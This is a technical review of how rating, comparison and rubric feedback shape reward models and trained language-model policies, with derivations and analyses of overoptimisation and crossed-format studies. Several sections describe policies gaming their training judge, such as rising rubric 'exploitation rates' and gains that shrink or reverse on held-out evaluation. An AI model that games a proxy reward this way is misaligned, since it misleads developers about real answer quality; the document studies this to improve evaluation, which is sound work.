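Psychologists found similar effects in people long before anyone used language models as judges. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, $24 against $20. Hsee argued that most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number, whereas a torn cover is obviously a defect.

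Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two options to everyone and changed only the task. One road-safety programme would reduce casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% preferred the programme with fewer casualties. Moving from ratings to comparisons changes both what judges see and what they have to do, so either change could affect the result. Seeing both dictionaries helped people notice a feature that mattered, while seeing both answers led Tripathi and colleagues' judges to reward features they had been told to ignore, so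 neither study shows that one format is always right.

### From a judge's weights to a reward model

A policy trained on comparisons never meets the judge's weights directly if a reward model stands in between. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what gets through. They prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average over compared pairs of

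KL(judge's choice probabilities ‖ reward model's choice probabilities)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Training therefore pulls the reward model towards reproducing the judge's choices, whatever the reasons behind them. If a judge picks the more assertive of two equally accurate answers 80% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of assertiveness.

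A reward model can't always fit the judge's preferences exactly. Tripathi and colleagues found that a Llama 3 judge with 70 billion parameters gave inconsistent preferences in 7.6% of samples from one dataset, for example preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences, so the reward model learns the closest match. With ratings, regression moves the reward model towards the average rating, so it also picks up the judge's weights in that format.

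### How much of a gain should carry over

If two formats reward partly different qualities, some of the gain in one will be missing in the other even when nothing has gone wrong. Best-of-n selection allows an exact calculation. Take all the answers the base model might write to one prompt, and let T be an answer's score in the training format and H its score in the held-out format. Standardise both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across these answers. If T and H are jointly normal with correlation r, then

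H = rT + √(1 − r²) · U

where U is a standard normal variable that is independent of T. Picking the answer with the highest T has no systematic effect on U, which still averages zero. The expected gain in H is therefore r times the expected gain in T.

The highest of 64 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34. If scores in the two formats correlate at r = 0.4, best-of-64 selection raises the training-format score by 2.34 standard deviations and the held-out score by 0.4 × 2.34 = 0.94. Retention, the held-out gain divided by the training-format gain, is therefore 40%. It is also 40% for best-of-4, where the gains are 1.03 and 0.41. Selecting from more samples widens the gap between the two gains but doesn't change their ratio.

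Retention can be higher than r when gains are measured as win rates. Suppose the opponent on each prompt is another random answer from the base model, so the base model's win rate is 50%. The best of 64 answers beats a fresh one 64/65 of the time, or about 98%, in the training format. In the held-out format, it wins about 75% of the time if there are no ties. The gains are 48 and 25 points, so retention is 52% even though r is still 0.4. This happens because win rates can't exceed 100%, which compresses the larger gain more than the smaller one. Evaluators should account for this when comparing measured retention with a correlation.

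The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The correlation is between different answers to the same prompt. A correlation across a whole dataset can be much higher, because some prompts are easy and get good answers in both formats.
- The relationship between T and H is linear all the way up to the best answers. Judges may well agree about what makes an answer poor and disagree about what makes it excellent, in which case retention would fall as n grows.
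- The system selects on T itself. In practice it selects on a reward model's output or on a few noisy judgements, and evaluators then collect new ones.

The last assumption is easy to relax. Let S be the score used for selection. If S is jointly normal with T and H, the expected gain in each format is the correlation of S with that format's score, multiplied by the same 2.34. So

retention = corr(S, H) / corr(S, T)

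Suppose a developer selects answers using a single noisy rating of each, and the selected answers show a gain of 2.34 on those ratings. If two ratings of the same answer correlate at 0.6, and a rating correlates at 0.4 with the held-out score, the gain will be about 1.4 on new ratings and 0.94 on the held-out score. Retention, the held-out gain divided by the gain on new ratings, is then two thirds. The drop from 2.34 to 1.4 comes from noise in the original ratings and would appear even if the format stayed the same. Only the further drop to 0.94 is due to the held-out format.

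None of this can turn a gain into a loss as long as the correlation with the held-out score is positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about a reward model whose scores are the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting on those scores partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises less than expected but never falls.

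### Why a reversal takes a trade-off

For the held-out score to fall, the policy has to give up something that the held-out format rewards in exchange for something that the training format rewards more. A small example needs only two qualities, accuracy and assertiveness. Suppose judges' scores in the two formats are

training score = 1 × accuracy + 2 × assertiveness

held-out score = 1 × accuracy + 0.1 × assertiveness

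and that training costs the policy 0.2 units of accuracy and gains it 1 unit of assertiveness. Its training score changes by −0.2 + 2 = +1.8 and its held-out score by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The evaluator sees a large improvement in one format and a small decline in the other, from the same answers.

These weights are invented, but the condition for a reversal is general. The training score rises if the model loses less than 2 units of accuracy for each unit of assertiveness it gains, while the held-out score falls if it loses more than 0.1. Any loss between those two rates therefore raises the training score and lowers the held-out score. The more the two formats' weights differ, the wider this range is.

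The same weights need not cause a reversal under best-of-n. If accuracy and assertiveness vary independently among the base model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the two scores have a correlation of

1.2 / (√5 × √1.01) = 0.53

and best-of-64 selection raises the held-out score by 0.53 × 2.34 = 1.25 standard deviations. Accuracy itself goes up by about 1.05, because some of the 64 answers are both accurate and assertive, and the selection tends to find them. With these weights, the correlation becomes negative only if accuracy and assertiveness have a correlation below −0.57 among the base model's answers.

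Reinforcement learning can go beyond those answers. Early in training, a policy can probably improve both qualities at once, for instance by dropping pointless hedges and correcting obvious mistakes. Once it has used up the improvements that cost nothing, only trades remain. Suppose an early stage adds 0.5 to each quality, and each later stage makes the trade described above:

| Stage | Accuracy | Assertiveness | Training score | Held-out score |
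|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free improvements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| One trade | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| Two trades | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.35 |
| Six trades | −0.7 | 6.5 | 12.3 | −0.05 |

An evaluator who tested only the policy after two trades would report that the gain had shrunk from 5.1 to 0.35, and would miss that the held-out score was already falling. After six trades, the policy is worse than the base model in the held-out format. A real policy would run into limits long before its assertiveness reached 6.5, but the example shows that the same process can first shrink a gain and then reverse it.

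A reversal does not show which format is right. If a developer trained on the second set of weights instead, and the policy gained 0.2 units of accuracy but lost 1 unit of assertiveness, its score would rise by 0.1 in the training format and fall by 1.8 in the other. Users who care about accuracy would still be better off. To decide which result to believe, an evaluator has to find out which qualities changed.

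### How optimisation pressure changes the outcome

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this kind of rise and fall in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard model's score rose at first and then fell.

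They described the curves in terms of distance from the initial policy, d = √KL, where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the initial one. For best-of-n this is easy to compute, since KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.2 and best-of-60,000 a KL of about 10. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

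The two constants, α and β, correspond roughly to shrinkage and reversal. In the correlation model, the expected gain from best-of-n grows almost in proportion to d, so the held-out score follows a nearly straight line with a lower slope than the training score. Gao and colleagues likewise interpret the gap between the slope of the reward model's own score and α as the effect of noise. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

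These curves don't apply directly to a change in feedback format, because the gold model and the smaller reward models in this experiment shared a format. The gold score fell because the smaller models copied the gold model inaccurately, whereas in the accuracy example the held-out score falls even if the reward model copies the judge perfectly. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and a difference between formats can be such a mismatch. The shape of the curve should carry over wherever policies run out of ways to raise the training score without lowering the held-out score, but the fitted constants should not.

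The amount of optimisation is also hard to compare between methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL distance does not mean the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

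*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites later studies that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models, or penalising uncertain scores, reduces the decline.

Their own experiments measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted far better than M or √M, though for the smallest reward model it was hard to distinguish from log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times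 as much data increases the achievable gain only modestly.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy at divergence K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. For best-of-64 the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, slightly above the 2.34 it gains with perfect selection. With limited data, a second limit grows with √(log M), and they recommend increasing K in line with log M. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges. They also reweighted or selected existing answers rather than retraining a policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about trades that appear only when reinforcement learning produces new kinds of answers.

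More data should reduce errors in the reward model but not differences between formats. A reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons will probably match the judge's choices better than one trained on 600, including any preference for assertive answers. The developer can then optimise for longer before the comparison win rate starts to fall, which allows more changes that win comparisons but lower the ratings.

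## Running a crossed test with two training formats and two evaluation formats

Suppose a policy trained on comparisons gains 10 points when judges compare answers and 5 when they rate them. Training may have taught the policy things that only help in comparisons, or ratings may halve every policy's gain, for instance because they produce more ties. Testing a second policy, trained on ratings, in both formats can help separate these explanations. If ratings halve all gains, whichever policy leads by comparison will also lead by rating, with half the margin. If each policy leads in its own training format, a uniform reduction in gains can't be the only cause.

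### How the crossed design works

1. A base model writes several answers to each training prompt.
2. The same judge gives feedback on these answers in both formats.
3. The developer trains one policy on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and keeps everything else as similar as possible.
4. The base model and both policies answer a set of new prompts, for which a fixed opponent's answers are also available.
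5. Evaluators judge all the answers in both formats and calculate each policy's gain over the base model.

This produces four gains. Write C for the gain of the comparison-trained policy and R for the gain of the rating-trained policy, with a subscript for the evaluation format. The match effect adds up the lead that each policy has in its own format:

match effect = (C_comp − R_comp) + (R_rate − C_rate)

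To see what this measures, suppose each gain is the sum of three parts: the policy's general improvement q, an amount e that depends only on the evaluation format, and a bonus m that a policy gets only in its own training format. Then the two brackets are

C_comp − R_comp = q_C − q_R + m

R_rate − C_rate = q_R − q_C + m

and they add up to 2m. Dividing by two gives the bonus per policy. A policy that is better overall, perhaps because it had more training data, leads in one bracket and trails by the same amount in the other. A lenient evaluation format raises both policies equally and drops out within its bracket. The base model's win rate drops out too, so the match effect can be calculated from the policies' win rates alone. Retention does require the base model's results.

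The total can be misleading when a format scales gains instead of adding a fixed amount to them. Suppose the two policies gain 10 and 6 points when measured by comparison, and ratings halve every gain, to 5 and 3. The formula then gives (10 − 6) + (3 − 5) = 2 points, even though neither policy has an advantage in its own format. A positive total is therefore weak evidence by itself. Uniform shrinkage can make the second bracket small, but it can't make both brackets positive.

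### What people thought of the two policies

Bansal and colleagues ran this design with GPT-3.5-Turbo providing all the training feedback. It gave 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons of answers by Alpaca-7B, which cost about $150 and $600 respectively. They trained a regression reward model on the ratings and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the comparisons. Both reward models were versions of Alpaca-7B tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers for each of 553 new prompts.

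The prompts came from four public evaluation sets: 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness set and 80 from Vicuna. The opponent was DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In both formats, a single crowd worker made each judgement. A randomly chosen Alpaca-7B answer represented the base model.

By comparison, the base model had a win rate of 33.9% against DaVinci-003, the rating-trained policy 39.2% and the comparison-trained policy 45.1%. The gains in both formats, in points, were as follows:

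| Human evaluation | Comparison-trained policy | Rating-trained policy | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 11.2 | 5.3 | comparison-trained, by 5.9 |
| By rating | 4.3 | 5.0 | rating-trained, by 0.7 |

An evaluator who collected only comparisons would conclude that comparison feedback works twice as well as ratings, while one who collected only ratings would see almost no difference, with a slight edge for the rating-trained policy. The match effect is the sum of the two gaps, 5.9 + 0.7 = 6.6 points, or 3.3 per policy.

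The comparison-trained policy keeps 4.3 / 11.2 = 38% of its gain in the held-out format. The rating-trained policy keeps 5.3 / 5.0 = 106%, so it does slightly better in the format it did not train on. Dividing the rating gain by the comparison gain for both policies is a more useful test of uniform shrinkage, which would produce the same percentage for both. The results are 38% for the comparison-trained policy and 94% for the rating-trained one.

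The design also allows a fairer test of which feedback is better. Averaged over the two evaluation formats, the comparison-trained policy gained 7.8 points and the rating-trained policy gained 5.2. Comparison feedback may therefore have worked somewhat better in this experiment, but by less than half the margin found when evaluating with comparisons alone.

It is not clear why the two reward models picked answers that appealed to judges in different formats. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgements, and one case shows how a difference could arise. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of requirements, and neither answer met them all. Three people who rated the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules. But two of the three people who compared the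 answers preferred the second. One found it more sensible, and the other found the first boring. A reward model trained on many such comparisons could learn to score lively answers above those that follow instructions more closely. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which people give denser answers higher ratings but care more about accuracy when comparing. The researchers did not measure which qualities distinguished their two policies.

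### Repeats within the same study

Bansal and colleagues changed the setup in three ways and also split the results by prompt set. The next table shows each policy's lead in its own format, in points of win rate:

| Experiment | Comparison-trained policy's lead by comparison | Rating-trained policy's lead by rating | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, human judges | 5.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
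| RoBERTa reward models | 3.4 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Ratings converted to comparisons | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Open Assistant prompts only | 5.9 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| Vicuna prompts only | 5.7 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness prompts only | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The RoBERTa experiment replaced the Alpaca-7B reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model of a different design. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the comparison-trained policy won 47.3% by comparison and 42.0% by rating, and the rating-trained policy won 43.9% by comparison and 47.7% by rating. The researchers list no base model for this experiment, but in the fine-tuning experiment, which used the same prompts, opponent and judge, Alpaca-7B won 36.9% by comparison and 41.9% by rating. Against this baseline, the comparison-trained policy gained 10.4 points by comparison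 but only 0.1 by rating, so its retention is about 1%. The rating-trained policy gained 5.8 points by rating and 7.0 by comparison.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the choice of reward model affected the weights of the policy, not just the selection of answers. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and each reward model picked its favourites. The researchers then trained a copy of Alpaca-7B to imitate each set of favourites and drew a single answer per test prompt from each copy. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-Turbo again served as the judge, and the gains were smaller:

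| GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluation | Comparison-trained policy | Rating-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| By rating | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Retention is 17% for the comparison-trained policy and 243% for the rating-trained one. The second figure is better explained by the evaluation format than by unusually good generalisation from rating feedback, since comparisons showed larger gains for both policies. The rating-trained policy still had the larger gain by rating. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret without a second policy, because it depends both on how well the policy generalises and on whether one format tends to show larger gains.

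The small match effect may reflect weak training. Imitating selected answers gives the policy only part of the benefit of selecting them, and the 5,000 prompts came from the data used to create Alpaca-7B, so they offered little new. Because the gains were also small, the small match effect is not evidence that fine-tuning avoids the problem.

In the main experiment, the two reward models differed in their loss functions as well as their feedback, so the difference in loss could have contributed to the match effect. In the conversion experiment, the researchers removed this difference by converting ratings of the same prompt's answers into winners and losers, dropping the ties, and training a RoBERTa reward model on the resulting pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The match effect was 6.3 points, compared with 9.1 when the rating-trained reward model used regression, so most of the effect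 remained when both reward models used the same loss. The 2.8-point drop could come from the change in loss, from discarding the 57% of pairs that had tied ratings, or from chance.

The breakdown by prompt set leaves out Koala, and the researchers do not name the judge, which was probably GPT-3.5-Turbo. If people had judged these answers, the comparison-trained policy would have needed a win rate of about 28% on the Koala prompts to average the reported 45.1%, well below the 49% to 54% it won on the other three sets. The breakdown therefore probably adds nothing to the human evidence, but it suggests that the effect did not come from a single prompt set.

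### How much chance could explain

A win rate based on N prompts has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the win rate expressed as a fraction. With 553 prompts and a win rate near 45%, this is 2.1 points. The match effect combines four win rates. If their errors are independent, its standard error is

√(2.1² + 2.1² + 2.1² + 2.1²) = 4.2 points

The main result, 6.6 points, is 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 15. This is suggestive, but if there were no match effect, a result at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in nine.

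The errors are not independent, because both policies answered the same prompts and faced the same opponent's answers. A prompt on which DaVinci-003 did badly helps both policies, so its effect largely cancels in the difference between their scores. If the two policies' scores in each format have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Ties also reduce it, since a score of one half is never far from the average. An evaluator with the individual judgements can avoid these guesses by calculating the match effect for each prompt and taking the standard error of the average.

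Other sources of error work in the opposite direction. If a few crowd workers did much of the judging, their personal habits would affect many prompts at once. Reward model training also adds randomness, since another run on the same feedback would select somewhat different answers. Bansal and colleagues trained each reward model with three random seeds, but a standard error based only on the number of prompts leaves out the variation between seeds.

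The human evidence for a true crossover is weaker than the total suggests. In the comparison evaluation, the comparison-trained policy leads by 5.9 points, which is about two standard errors from zero. In the rating evaluation, the rating-trained policy leads by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. That lead would disappear if the comparison-trained policy won three or four of the prompts it lost.

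Without a secure crossover, shrinkage could again explain part of the match effect. Together, the two policies gained 16.5 points by comparison and 9.3 by rating, a ratio of 0.56. If ratings simply multiplied every gain by 0.56, the comparison-trained policy would have gained 6.3 points by rating instead of 4.3, and the rating-trained policy 3.0 instead of 5.0. The comparison-trained policy would then have led by 3.3 points, and the formula would have given a match effect of 2.6. Shrinkage therefore leaves about 4 of the 6.6 points unexplained, which is little more than one standard error.

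Ties are one likely cause of shrinkage. If a policy ties on a share t of prompts and wins a share w of the rest, its win rate is

½t + (1 − t)w

so ties multiply any difference in w by 1 − t. In the earlier annotation data, people tied about 41% of pairs by rating and 31% by comparison. The interface for comparisons encouraged this gap, because it labelled the tie option "Use Sparingly". At those rates, ties would reduce gains of 11.2 and 5.3 points by comparison to 9.6 and 4.5 by rating. They could therefore account for some of the shrinkage, but not for the fall from 11.2 to 4.3.

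Ties could also produce a small crossover if one policy had more of them than the other. Suppose two policies both win 40% of the prompts that have a clear winner. If one ties on 40% of all prompts and the other on 50%, their win rates are 44% and 45%. That one-point lead is larger than the 0.7-point lead in the human ratings. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately for each policy would show whether this happened.

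The repeats strengthen the case, though not as much as independent experiments would. In all seven rows of the table above, each policy leads in its own format. With RoBERTa reward models, the match effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the rating-trained policy leads by 5.7 points when evaluated by rating, a gap much harder to attribute to a handful of prompts. But every experiment used Alpaca-7B's answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback, and DaVinci-003 as the opponent, and the conversion experiment reused the comparison-trained policy from the RoBERTa experiment. A peculiarity of the shared prompts or feedback could shift all the results in the same direction. Each prompt set is too small to be strong evidence on its own, with standard errors of roughly 7 points for Open Assistant, 9 for the helpfulness set and 11 for Vicuna.

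The human evaluators gave none of the training feedback, so the policies could not have learned their personal tastes. A match effect in the evaluators' judgements would have to come from something that GPT-3.5-Turbo and people have in common when they use the same format. The RoBERTa and fine-tuning experiments do not have this advantage, because GPT-3.5-Turbo provided both the training feedback and the evaluations.

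The two formats also differed in their instructions about reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to think step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its choice when comparing answers. If the same prompts were used for evaluation, part of the match effect with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge could come from the difference between judging with and without reasoning. A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions about reasoning in both formats. The unequal amounts of training data are less of a concern, because if more data made one policy better in both formats, the match effect would stay about the same.

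A match effect probably exists in this setup, but its size is uncertain. The result is a good reason to check gains in a second format, but it does not justify subtracting 3.3 points from another team's win rate. Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo are also far behind current models, so the effect may differ in size or be absent with stronger judges and policies.

### Few experiments have crossed both sides

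Bansal and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. No independent team appears to have repeated the full design since then, and the closest experiments each lack part of it. Tripathi and colleagues followed up on the difference between formats but studied judges rather than trained policies. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, describes recurring mismatches between feedback, optimisation and evaluation in current practice.

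*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a crossed test for text. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers per prompt and used different sources of feedback to choose the better one. They then trained the model on the chosen and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. The feedback sources included Skywork, a reward model trained on preference pairs; a checklist for each prompt, scored by a larger Qwen model and, where possible, by small programs; and the same larger model rating answers from 0 to 100 without a checklist.

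The researchers tested the policies on several benchmarks. AlpacaEval compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, while FollowBench checks whether answers satisfy specific constraints:

| Source of training feedback | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | FollowBench answers meeting all constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.5 | 71.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 44.8 | 69.5 |
| Checklists | 36.2 | 75.3 |
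| Ratings without a checklist | 28.8 | 70.3 |

The Skywork and checklist policies each lead on the test that resembles their training feedback, which is consistent with a match effect. The Skywork policy leads by 8.6 points in comparisons. The checklist policy leads by 5.8 points on FollowBench, which is itself a kind of checklist, and the Skywork policy scores below the base model there. But the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and judges, and adding the two leads would be meaningless because one is in win rate and the other is in constraint satisfaction.

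Other benchmarks in the same study weaken the pattern. On Arena-Hard, which also compares answers, the Skywork policy led by only 0.5 points. On InFoBench, which checks requirements, the Skywork policy gained 3.9 points over the base model, while the checklist policy gained 6.0. AlpacaEval's correction for answer length cuts the Skywork policy's lead on that benchmark from 8.6 to 4.4 points, so some of the apparent match effect may come from a preference for longer answers on one benchmark.

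The policy trained on ratings without a checklist is a useful control because its feedback came from the same larger model. It did worse than the checklist policy on all these benchmarks, including the ones that compare answers, but none of them asked for a single overall rating, so it was never tested in the format it was trained on. The rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues have the same gap. Their rubric-trained policy beat one trained on plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark scored with rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA result suggests that the rubric-trained policy learned something useful beyond satisfying rubrics, but it doesn't show whether the rating-trained policy would have scored higher if both had been evaluated with overall ratings.

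Two experiments with image generators reached opposite conclusions about whether ratings or comparisons are better feedback. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on people's ratings of images and another on their comparisons, using images from the same pool of generators. They then used each reward model to train an image policy. They concluded that the rating-trained reward model led to finer texture and fewer flaws, and they adopted ratings for their final system. Their evidence is side-by-side sample images, with no scores in either format. The instructions to annotators also differed. Raters scored quality and fidelity separately, while those who compared images had to prioritize agreement with the prompt, then structural errors, then texture and beauty.

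Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that training on comparisons worked better than training on scores. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO in two ways. One policy received scores from a reward model called UnifiedReward. For the other, a related model compared every pair of images in a group of eight, and each image's share of wins became its reward. On new prompts, UnifiedReward gave the base model an average score of 3.04, the score-trained policy 3.14 and the comparison-trained policy 3.26. The comparison-trained policy did better even on the score that the other policy had trained to raise, which is the opposite of a match effect for score-based evaluation. It also led on three image-quality measures that neither policy had used in training.

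The researchers' explanation involves the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all eight images have nearly the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it can make differences of hundredths of a point affect the policy as much as differences of whole points. In their experiment, the score-trained policy's images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style as its reward rose. Win rates are more spread out than scores, so they are less prone to this problem.

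This result does not refute the findings of Bansal and colleagues, because the two reward models were different and the design lacked an evaluation by comparison. But it shows that one policy can be so much better overall that it leads in both formats. A match effect could still exist in such a case, as a smaller lead in the other policy's format, but measuring it would take all four results. It is also not settled which format produces better policies in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in mathematics and speech where training on pairs did better, and an earlier study of Atari games where neither approach was consistently ahead.

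The available work on speech studies models that predict sound quality rather than policies that generate speech. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) converts listeners' ratings into pairs and tests how well reward models pick the higher-rated recording. All the models struggled when the ratings were close. This test can't show which recording listeners would have chosen if they had heard both together. *PrefSQA* (2026) avoids ratings and predicts listeners' preferences directly, on the grounds that rating tests and preference tests use substantially different setups.

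*Prometheus 2* (2024) reports results for judges in three of the four combinations of training and evaluation format, omitting how well a judge trained only on comparisons could rate answers. The researchers trained language models to rate answers, to compare them, or both. For Mixtral, the larger model, training on ratings alone raised the average correlation with GPT-4's ratings from 0.54 to 0.63 but cut accuracy in comparisons from 74.6% to 64.4%. Training on comparisons alone gave 75.4%. For the smaller model, Mistral-7B, training on ratings hardly changed accuracy in comparisons.

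Averaging the weights of a rating-trained judge and a comparison-trained judge produced a model that outperformed both in both formats. With Mixtral, the merged judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with GPT-4's, and its accuracy in comparisons was 79.2%. Feedback from such a judge might reduce the match effect in policies trained on it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

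## Testing a rubric-trained policy without its rubric

The crossed design needs two trained policies. A team that has trained only one, on rubric rewards, can run a simpler test against the base model. Both models answer the same new prompts, and judges pick the better answer without knowing which model wrote it, once with the prompt's rubric and once without. The judges should be the same models both times, or at least models of the same class, so that a change of verdict can't come from swapping a weak judge for a strong one. A 50% win rate against the base model means no gain.

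This test can't estimate a match effect with only one policy, but it can detect a reversal. A reversal is harder to explain away than a smaller gain, because uniform shrinkage can't move a win rate from above 50% to below it.

### When the training judge misreads the rubric

Before running this test, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at a separate problem, a training judge that applies the rubric badly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini checked the criteria in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checked them in another. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed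 on 92% in both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

The rate is the share of points newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B as training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Because the rate is a share, some of the rise may reflect fewer real improvements late in training rather than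 more false ones. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by accepting one half of a two-part requirement, inferring a claim that the answer never made, or crediting an answer for being on the right topic.

The two medical policies also diverged on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. Both started at 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper's text reports a loss of a quarter, but its table of scores gives 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

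HealthBench is also a rubric evaluation, so all of this evidence comes from the same format as the training feedback. An evaluator with only this evidence would conclude that a good training judge solves the problem.

### The same judges without the rubric

The researchers then took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the one that looked healthy, and compared it with its base model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both times:

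| | Without rubric: base model | Without rubric: trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: base model | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: trained policy | 304 | 69 |

On these prompts, the trained policy's win rate is 86% with the rubric, 36 points above an even split, and 18% without it, 32 points below. Winning a prompt with the rubric barely predicts winning it without the rubric. Without the rubric, judges preferred the trained policy on 18% of the prompts it had won with the rubric and 14% of those it had lost.

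The judges without a rubric saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then overall. They did this in both orders. The researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
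| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's answers were more complete and nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters against 2,100, but each of the three judges gave them a lower average overall score.

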